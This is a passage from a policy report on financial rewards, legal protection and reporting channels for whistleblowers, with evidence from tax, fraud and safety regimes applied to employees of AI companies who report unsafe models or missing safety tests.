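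Awards can also go to people who report safety problems. Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer at Hyundai, reported in 2016 that the company and its affiliate Kia had mishandled engine defects. Hyundai fired him that year. In 2021, five years after his report, the US road safety regulator paid him more than $24 million, 30% of the $81 million it had collected from the two companies. His case is fairly similar to that of an engineer who reports a defective AI model, but no AI regulator has a programme like this.

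#### Britain

Britain has begun to pay large rewards for information about unpaid tax. The tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), used to pay informants small, discretionary sums, totalling about £1 million in 2023/24, according to Clifford Chance's *A sign of things to come* (2025). In November 2025, HMRC published guidance on a Strengthened Reward Scheme. The scheme took effect on 6 April 2026, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

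According to HMRC's *Reporting serious tax avoidance or evasion*, an informant may receive 15% to 30% of the tax collected, excluding penalties and interest, if their information leads HMRC to collect at least £1.5 million. The smallest reward in that range is £225,000, and five rewards of that size would exceed the total HMRC paid to informants in 2023/24. But HMRC doesn't have to pay anyone, and it warns that payment may take years.

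Some of HMRC's conditions would work badly for AI whistleblowers. HMRC accepts anonymous reports but won't pay for them, so an insider would have to choose between anonymity and a reward. It tells informants not to tell anyone they are reporting, with no exception for lawyers. It also gives no feedback, which was the main complaint of whistleblowers who went to the Financial Conduct Authority.

Britain has done less to reward people who report other economic crime. The Competition and Markets Authority pays up to £250,000 for information about cartels. Nick Ephgrave, while director of the Serious Fraud Office, argued strongly for American-style rewards and acknowledged that his office might be missing many leads without them. These rewards were still only a proposal at the end of 2025. HMRC's scheme doesn't cover bribery, investment fraud or unsafe AI.

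#### California's privacy bill

In February 2026, Assemblymember Pilar Schiavo introduced AB 2021, a bill to pay people who report violations of California's consumer privacy law. The state's privacy regulator sponsored the bill, and Maureen Mahoney, its deputy director of policy, argued that protection from retaliation alone "does little to motivate whistleblowers to take the first step" (CalPrivacy, 2026). The regulator also expected to benefit, because insiders would bring it better cases.

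Under the bill, whistleblowers would have received 15% to 33% of the fines collected, depending on how useful their information was and how much they helped, according to Mondaq. They would have needed a private lawyer to qualify, and the regulator could have charged the company an additional penalty to pay that lawyer. This combination is sensible because a lawyer filters out weak claims and the whistleblower doesn't bear the cost. Unlike SB 53, the bill would also have protected contractors from retaliation.

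The bill failed. LegiScan's *CA AB2021* (2026) records no action after 2 March, when the Assembly referred the bill to two committees. Mahoney said at a board meeting on 1 May that it was unlikely to advance that year but that Schiavo remained committed to the idea, according to the transcript, CalPrivacy's *Meeting of California Privacy Protection Agency* (2026). National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws* (2026) reports that the legislature has since closed its session, so supporters will need a new bill.

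According to Mahoney, the bill failed because the Assembly's privacy committee thought existing protection in the Labor Code was sufficient, and that any financial incentives should apply to a broad range of laws rather than to privacy alone. A broader bill could include SB 53, and so allow awards for AI reports, but it would also affect many more industries and would probably face more opponents.

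### Why a share of a small fine is too little

SB 53 has no award programme. If California added one that paid 10% to 30% of each penalty, a whistleblower would receive $100,000 to $300,000 from the maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation. For someone earning $557,000 a year in salary and equity, that is between about nine weeks' and six and a half months' pay. If a lawyer took a third, she would keep $67,000 to $200,000 before tax. The SEC pays awards only when penalties exceed $1 million, so if California also copied that threshold, she would receive nothing.

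The next table repeats the calculation for larger penalties. None of these laws or proposals is known to offer awards to AI insiders, so the payments are hypothetical.

| Penalty | Award of 10% to 30% | Years of pay at $557,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million: one violation of SB 53 | $100,000 to $300,000 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| $3 million: a repeat violation of New York's RAISE Act | $300,000 to $900,000 | 0.5 to 1.6 |
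| $30 million: 30 days at the $1 million a day in the draft federal bill | $3 million to $9 million | 5 to 16 |
| $150 million: 3% of $5 billion in turnover, under the EU's AI Act | $15 million to $45 million | 27 to 81 |

These figures still overstate the value of an award, because most reports don't lead to a penalty. Suppose the engineer thinks that reporting carries a 50% chance of costing her a year's pay and a 10% chance of producing a penalty. Her expected loss is $278,500. For her expected award to match that, the penalty would have to be about $9.3 million if the award is 30%, or about $28 million if it is 10%. A $1 million penalty would give her an expected award of at most $30,000. These probabilities are guesses, and a person with a strong conscience won't decide on money alone.

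When the penalty is small, even a larger percentage of it can't make up for a whistleblower's lost pay. Beri and Baker suggest paying AI whistleblowers more than the usual 10% to 30% unless the penalty is very high, but they say the award must always be smaller than the penalty. Otherwise a company and an employee could arrange a violation, collect the award, pay the fine and split the difference. With a $1 million penalty, the award must therefore stay below $1 million, which is less than two years' pay.

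A legislature that wants awards to influence AI insiders therefore has to raise the penalties, most simply by tying them to revenue. Beri and Baker cite the economist Yehonatan Givati, whose model implies that the best award rises with the company's gain from breaking the law and with what the whistleblower loses by reporting. Both are large in AI. Beri and Baker also warn that companies might cite a very generous programme to argue against other rules, such as mandatory audits, and suggest that policymakers may do better to expand a programme gradually.

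Where fines are low or don't exist, public money is better spent on relief that replaces what the whistleblower lost. Relief doesn't encourage the collusion that Beri and Baker describe, since nobody profits from it. It can also go to someone who prevented a violation by warning a regulator before a model's release. Under a pure award scheme, she would have earned more by keeping quiet until the company had broken the law.

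### Do rewards crowd out conscience?

Some people object that paying for reports could discourage those who would have reported out of conscience, an effect economists call crowding out. Potential whistleblowers may not want to be seen as reporting for money, or the offer may make them think of the decision as a transaction. Crowding out could matter a great deal in AI if insiders resemble the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample, most of whom appeared to have a moral motive.

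Experiments on whether rewards increase reporting have given mixed results. Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel's *The Incentives Matrix* (2010) surveyed more than 2,000 employees about how they would respond to misconduct under different legal rules. It found that offering money could sometimes reduce reporting, particularly when the reward was small and people found the misconduct morally offensive. Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo's *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020) used a laboratory experiment in which participants could report law-breaking that harmed the public. Rewards made reporting significantly more likely and did not substantially crowd out the other motives studied. Beri and Baker cite a 2023 literature review by Wallmeier, which found that rewards increase reporting but that the evidence on whether they crowd out other motives is conflicting.

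These findings don't show for certain what an AI researcher would do, because Feldman and Lobel's respondents only said how they would behave, and laboratory participants don't risk their careers. Still, the results suggest that a small reward is the riskiest kind to offer. An offer of $100,000 would do little to reassure someone who earns that much in nine weeks, but it would let the company's lawyers tell a court that she reported for money.

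Real cases offer some reassurance. The pharmaceutical whistleblowers whom Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed stood to gain financially, yet the motives they cited most were integrity, justice and altruism. The only person Beri and Baker found in their sample who might have acted for money alone was Harry Markopolos, the investigator who correctly accused Bernard Madoff of fraud. However, these samples can't show how many people a reward deterred from reporting, because they leave out anyone who stayed silent. People also have a reason to make their own motives sound good.

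### Do rewards attract bad reports?

The other main objection is that money attracts bad reports. The magazine Tax Adviser says HMRC's scheme could bring a significant rise in vexatious or opportunistic reports and strain HMRC's capacity to assess them. The SEC's experience suggests that the strain is real, although two people sent a large share of its tips.

Even without a reward, legal protection can give employees a reason to lie. In a laboratory experiment on protection without rewards, Lydia Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider (*Whistleblower Protection*, 2020) found that participants made more true reports when protection was easy to obtain, but also more false ones, because an employee who expected to be fired could protect herself by accusing her employer. The false reports made prosecutors less willing to investigate. Stricter evidence requirements reduced the problem,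 but they would exclude many AI insiders, who often have only part of the evidence. It is safer to protect anyone who reasonably believes their report and to require firm evidence only before paying an award.

Employers also worry that staff will go straight to the regulator instead of letting the company fix the problem. The SEC's award rules partly address this. If someone reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats her information as having arrived on the date of her internal report. However, the Dodd-Frank Act does not protect her until she reports to the SEC.

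It is harder to decide whether to pay people whose job is to find problems. HMRC excludes anyone whom the law requires to disclose the information, and the SEC generally excludes auditors and compliance staff. Beri and Baker think such limits may be reasonable, because auditors already have an incentive to report what they find. In AI, a similar rule would exclude safety researchers and outside evaluators, who are most likely to notice a missing test. The SEC makes an exception for compliance staff who reported internally and then waited at least 120 days. An AI programme could adopt the same exception with a much shorter wait, since a company can finish testing a model and release it in far less than four months.

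## Evidence that reporting channels and support work

A government deciding whether to pay for a mailbox, an advice line or an award scheme will want to know if such things work. That depends on four questions:

- Do people use the channel?
- Do their reports reveal real wrongdoing or danger?
- Does anyone then correct the problem?
- Do the people who reported come through unharmed?

A channel can do well on the first two questions and still fail on the others. In 2018 David Lochridge, director of marine operations at OceanGate, reported safety faults in the Titan, a submersible the company was building to take paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic. OceanGate fired him. He complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the part of the US labour department that enforces many whistleblowing laws, and the company sued him. OSHA was slow to investigate, and he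 eventually dropped the complaint. His warning was sound and he had found an authority to report to, but nobody stopped the dives. In June 2023 the Titan imploded, killing all five people aboard.

### Where the "40% of fraud" figure comes from

Ganz and Koch write that whistleblower protections "surface 40% of fraud" in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. They cite a 2018 law review article by Sonia Katyal. The figures appear to come from a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body that asks its members every two years about frauds they have investigated. In the 2016 edition, tips accounted for 39.1% of detections and internal audits for 16.5%.

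ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the latest edition, covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, internal audits 15% and reviews by managers 13%. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024) also reported 43% for tips, so the result is fairly stable.

The 40% figure is therefore about right for tips from all sources, but many tips don't come from employees. In the 2026 edition, employees sent 55% of tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%, while 14% were anonymous. Since tips exposed 43% of the frauds, tips from employees exposed about 24% (0.43 × 0.55), or at most about 30% if employees also sent all the anonymous ones. The survey can't show how many of these employees would have kept quiet without legal protection.

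The frauds in the survey differ from what an AI insider is likely to report. In 90% of cases, someone stole or misused the employer's property, for example by submitting false invoices. The company was the victim and normally wanted to know, whereas an engineer who reports a missing safety test is accusing the company itself. Only 6% of cases involved false financial statements, which usually deceive people outside the company.

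Tips exposed many frauds, but not especially early. Frauds exposed by tips had typically lasted 12 months, compared with seven months for those exposed by automated transaction monitoring and six for those exposed by surveillance. In 12 months, an AI company could finish a model, release it and start on the next one.

ACFE also found that organisations with a hotline or another formal reporting channel lost a median of $100,000 per fraud and discovered it after 11 months, compared with $150,000 and 17 months for those without one. This doesn't prove that the channel caused the difference, because small firms often lack both a hotline and other safeguards, such as an internal audit department. According to CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud*, 73% of companies in the survey had a hotline, but only 24% of those with fewer than 100 employees did.

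### Who exposes large corporate frauds

A better comparison for AI is a study of companies accused of deceiving outsiders. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009; published in the Journal of Finance in 2010) examined large American companies that investors had sued between 1996 and 2004. The economists began with 2,171 lawsuits, kept companies with at least $750 million in assets, and removed several groups of cases, including those that courts had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. That left 216 alleged frauds. For each one, they searched about 800 news articles to find out who had first brought the problem to light.

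Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, industry regulators and the media 13% each, auditors 10%, and the SEC 7%. A 2007 draft by Dyck and colleagues gave 19% for employees, which is why both figures are cited.

The economists credited only whoever started the exposure. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive the press called the Enron whistleblower. This rule may understate employees' contribution, because an employee could have secretly tipped off a journalist.

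Money seems to have made a large difference. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a reward under the False Claims Act, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in all other industries. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained after the researchers allowed for some other differences between industries. But the percentages imply that the health-care group contained only about two dozen companies.

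Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos tested the effect of rewards more directly in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021). They used decisions by American appeal courts that made it more rewarding to sue under the False Claims Act in some parts of the country. Whistleblowers in those areas then filed more lawsuits. The government also investigated for longer, and it joined and settled larger shares of the cases. If the extra money had mainly attracted worthless claims, those shares should have fallen. This is some of the best evidence that rewards can produce useful reports, but it concerns cases in which the government had lost money and could recover it.

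Legal protection alone had less effect. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the employee protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 changed how often employees exposed fraud. Over the same period, the share of fraud cases exposed by auditors rose from 6% to 24%, after a new standard gave them more responsibility for finding fraud. The study covered only about two years after the act, so it may have missed a slower change among employees.

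All these percentages leave out frauds that nobody discovered. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2024) estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds are normally discovered. The estimate is based on what came to light at Arthur Andersen's clients after the accounting firm collapsed in 2002. They had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to examine the old accounts closely. If employees expose 17% of the frauds that are discovered, they expose about 6% of all frauds.

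### Whether reports change what companies do

Whistleblowing may also deter companies from breaking the rules. Jaron Wilde's *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness* (2017) compared companies whose employees had filed complaints against them with OSHA under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to similar companies, before and after the complaints. The accused companies became less likely to have accounting irregularities and less aggressive in avoiding tax, and the improvement lasted at least two years.

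A complaint may have frightened managers into behaving better or led auditors to watch them more closely, and the public benefits either way. But employees tend to complain when a company's conduct is at its worst, so some of the improvement might have happened without the complaint.

In the ACFE survey, organisations that discovered a fraud dismissed 68% of the perpetrators, and 80% of the organisations changed their controls. CFO Brew reports that 56% of the organisations recovered nothing. In these cases, too, the employer was the victim and so had a strong reason to act.

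When the employer itself is at fault, the evidence is much less clear. The British government hired the accounting firm Grant Thornton to gather evidence on how well the country's whistleblowing law works. The firm's report, *Understanding the Effectiveness of the Whistleblowing Framework in Great Britain* (2025), draws on a review of 67 publications, six focus groups, and interviews with 14 whistleblowers, eight representatives of employers and 13 representatives of prescribed persons. The researchers did most of this work in late 2023.

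The researchers found that reports to prescribed persons had risen since 2018, which suggests people use the channels. But the researchers heard far more about failures than successes. Whistleblowers complained that employers had ignored them, run sham investigations or tried to discredit them, and many were disappointed in the regulators too. One said the law helped workers speak up but did not force employers to listen.

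Grant Thornton declined to say whether the system works overall. Its researchers warned that their evidence leans towards bad experiences because people whose employer listened and fixed the problem are hard to find. They had also asked whistleblowing organisations to nominate participants, and these organisations mostly meet people in trouble. The study can help identify ways the system can fail, but it can't show how often it does.

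National Law Review's *A Good Start* (2025) identifies a gap in the law. The law's three official aims are to give workers a route for reporting, protect them and improve workplace culture, and do not include correcting the wrongdoing. Regulators often treat a report as one piece of intelligence among many, and an employment tribunal decides only how the employer treated the whistleblower. The engineer could therefore win compensation for her dismissal while the company kept selling the untested model.

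### What happens to people who report

Beri and Baker's study, which includes Lochridge, used 30 cases drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project. The cases date from 1978 to 2020. Beri and Baker usually spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each one, consulting news reports, interviews and academic work.

| What happened | Share of the 30 cases |
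| --- | --- |
| Retaliation of any kind | 57% to 67% |
| Harassment | 27% to 37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20% to 30% |
| Death threats | 13% to 23% |
| Harm to the person's career | 43% to 57% |
| Benefit to the person's career | 17% to 30% |
| Person sought anonymity | 13% |

The figures are given as ranges because some information was missing. The researchers found clear retaliation in 17 cases and could not rule it out in three more, so the retaliation rate was between 57% and 67%. The four people who sought anonymity all had it at first, but two later lost it.

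The engineer can't use these figures to estimate how likely her employer is to retaliate, because whistleblowers who suffer retaliation, such as dismissal, make better news stories and are more likely to become well known. Suppose 1,000 people report wrongdoing and their employers retaliate against 200 of them. If 5% of those 200 become well known, compared with 1% of the other 800, a list of famous cases would contain ten people who suffered retaliation and eight who didn't. The retaliation rate on the list would be 56%, although the true rate is 20%.

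The choice of successful cases could have the opposite effect. If an employer dismisses someone at once and pays for her silence, she may never appear on a list. The sample also can't show how often reporting succeeds, because nearly everyone in it eventually got the truth out. The figure for anonymity is probably too low because the cases are famous, as Beri and Baker say. By comparison, about a third of the people who report to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority leave no contact details.

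Of the employee whistleblowers Dyck and colleagues could name, 82% said they had lost their job, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly because they exposed the fraud. But 45% of all the employee whistleblowers had not identified themselves, so the true share for the whole group could be anywhere from 45% to 90%, depending on what happened to them.

A survey that samples the whole workforce avoids much of this bias. *Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector* (Brown et al., 2008) reports a survey of 7,663 officials in 118 agencies. Of those who had reported wrongdoing, 22% said managers or colleagues had treated them badly as a result. The survey missed people who had already left, and most of the reports were internal. An engineer who reports a private company to a regulator probably runs a higher risk than an Australian official who tells a manager. But the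 survey suggests retaliation is less common than the famous cases imply, and an adviser who cites only those cases could frighten someone out of making a fairly safe report.

#### Legal claims

Reported success rates for whistleblowers' legal claims vary widely depending on what is counted. Grant Thornton calculated that 38% of whistleblowing claims in British employment tribunals ended in the employee's favour over the seven years to March 2021, compared with an average of 42% for all types of claim. Other publications that the firm reviewed put the success rate at between 3% and 21% for whistleblowers who go through the whole process. Settlements, which end many claims before a hearing, probably account for most of the gap between those rates and Grant Thornton's 38%.

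A whistleblower who settles may receive fair compensation, or may have settled only because they could not afford to continue. Some whistleblowers who won still felt that they had lost. One interviewee, who had lost both job and career, called it the worst experience of their life.

The researchers had a generative AI model extract information from tribunal decisions published between 2017 and 2023, but dropped the results as too inaccurate. Someone could still read a random sample of those decisions by hand to estimate how often claimants lost because the tribunal disbelieved them and how often they lost on a technical point, such as having told the wrong person.

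Richard Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) examined more than 700 decisions from the first three years of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act and found that employees won 3.6% of the cases OSHA decided and 6.5% of appeals to the labour department's judges. These figures are old and do not show what employees obtained by settling. The low win rates may help explain why Dyck and colleagues could not detect any effect of the act's protection on employees.

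#### Support services

There is less evidence on whether advice, counselling or grants improve outcomes for whistleblowers. Comparing whistleblowers who had a lawyer with those who did not would be misleading, because lawyers are more likely to take strong cases. A fair test of legal help or counselling would compare people who are similar apart from the help they received.

One study comes close to such a test for financial help. In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator when American states raised unemployment benefits, which made losing a job less costly. The benefits were not meant for whistleblowers, and most of the employees probably earned much less than AI engineers. But the result supports the idea that a secure income makes people more willing to report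 a danger. It also suggests that a fund should announce its support in advance, since a grant can't influence people's decision to report if they don't know about it.

### Do external channels weaken internal ones?

If employers are right that a strong external channel leads staff to bypass them, the channel could do harm by delaying fixes. A manager who hears about a missing test can order it the next day, while a regulator may need months to act.

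Most available evidence suggests that people try the company first. Three quarters of those who received SEC awards had reported internally. However, the SEC can pay more to someone who used the company's system, so its award winners may be unusually likely to have done so. In Beri and Baker's sample, half of the whistleblowers made their first report inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last one outside it. Many seem to have gone outside because reporting internally had failed.

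The best data on internal channels come from *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), by Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch. They obtained records of more than a million internal reports from NAVEX Global, which runs hotlines for other companies. Companies whose staff used the hotline more had fewer complaints to outside authorities and fewer lawsuits. In a summary for Harvard Business Review, they wrote that a one-standard-deviation increase in use of the system was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlement costs over three years.

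A busy hotline is therefore more likely to be a sign of trust than of a badly run company. But good managers may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits, so the hotline itself may not prevent lawsuits.

In Britain, reports to employers and to prescribed persons both appear to have increased, according to Grant Thornton. This suggests that one does not simply replace the other, although each might have grown faster alone. An external channel can also strengthen an internal one, because managers have more reason to listen when they know an employee could go to the regulator.

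None of these studies compares internal reporting at the same companies before and after an external channel opened. AI companies could allow that comparison by publishing how many internal reports they received each year before and after November 2025, when the EU AI Office opened its mailbox. AIWI's campaign for published policies already asks them for such figures. Until companies release them, the claim that external channels draw reports away from internal ones is mostly conjecture.

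### From accounting fraud to AI

Research on accounting fraud applies best to AI reports that describe similar misconduct. If a company says it passed every required test and an insider knows one never took place, an investigator can compare the statement with the records, much as an auditor compares sales figures with bank deposits. California's legal duty to follow a published safety framework lets investigators check more AI reports this way. The finding that employees expose problems that outsiders miss probably applies here too, since few people outside an AI company can see an unreleased model. Dyck and colleagues found that people with inside information were 15 percentage points more likely to detect a fraud than those who relied on public information, although the difference disappeared when they gave more weight to larger cases.

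The research is much harder to apply to a report that a model is dangerous when no rule forbids its release. Suppose the engineer believes that a model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster within a year. If the company releases it and nothing happens, she may still have been right, because nothing would happen 99 times out of 100. Nobody will ever know what the model would have done if the company withdraws it. In their fraud study, the economists could check their choice of whistleblower against share prices, which fell by about 20% in the two days around the news, but there is no similar way to check whether a report averted a disaster.

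An authority therefore shouldn't judge warnings of this kind by whether harm followed. It could ask several experts who don't know what happened afterwards whether the evidence available at the time justified delaying the release. Experts will disagree about this more than auditors disagree about whether a sale was invented, so the authority should publish how often they disagreed.

The findings on deterrence are also harder to apply to AI. A company has little reason to fear exposure if it has broken no rule and thinks its customers won't care. The findings on rewards don't carry over easily either. In Dyck and colleagues' study, whistleblowers who won cases over fraud against the government collected $46.7 million on average, but stopping a dangerous release recovers no money for a whistleblower to share.

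Research on physical safety may be more relevant. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos studied complaints about hazards, and aviation has long collected reports of near misses. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system that has received more than two million reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise people for unintentional violations that they report promptly. The system shows that people will report dangers before anyone is hurt if reporting protects them. But many of the reports concern the writer's own mistakes, and a pilot who admits mishearing an instruction has less to fear from her employer than someone who accuses their employer of hiding a test result.

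The small number of AI companies also limits how many cases researchers can study. Even with 216 cases, Dyck and colleagues had to draw conclusions from small groups within them. If an AI authority received 12 reports in a year and one proved serious, the long-run share of serious reports could plausibly be anything from under 1% to 38%. Researchers will have to study such cases one by one for many years before they can learn much from percentages.

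### When results from AI channels can be expected

California's SB 53 requires the Attorney General to publish an anonymised summary of reports from covered employees each year from 1 January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services must publish a similar summary of critical safety incidents from the same date. Both summaries must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, public safety or national security, so the first editions may contain little detail.

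A count of reports would help answer only the first of the four questions, and it would be ambiguous. If California received no reports in 2026, its AI companies may have behaved well, or their employees may not have known about the channel or trusted it. A survey of insiders, such as the one AIWI has designed with Coventry University, could help distinguish these explanations by asking whether people had seen something worrying and decided not to report it.

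It is too early to judge the other two authorities by their results. New York's AI enforcement unit dates only from November 2026, and the EU AI Office gained its main powers on 2 August. An investigation the AI Office opened that day would still be open in August 2027 if it took as long as the Financial Conduct Authority's supervisors took on average in 2021/22.

The AI Office also has to decide what to publish. The Whistleblower Directive asks member states to send the European Commission yearly figures on reports, investigations and their outcomes if these are available centrally, but the office itself has no such duty. Ganz and Koch would ideally like authorities to collect data on the compensation whistleblowers received as well. This would at least begin to show how much harm whistleblowers suffer, which official statistics usually omit. An authority could also ask every whistleblower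 it can still reach, one year and three years after the report, whether they have kept their job, what they now earn and whether they would report again.
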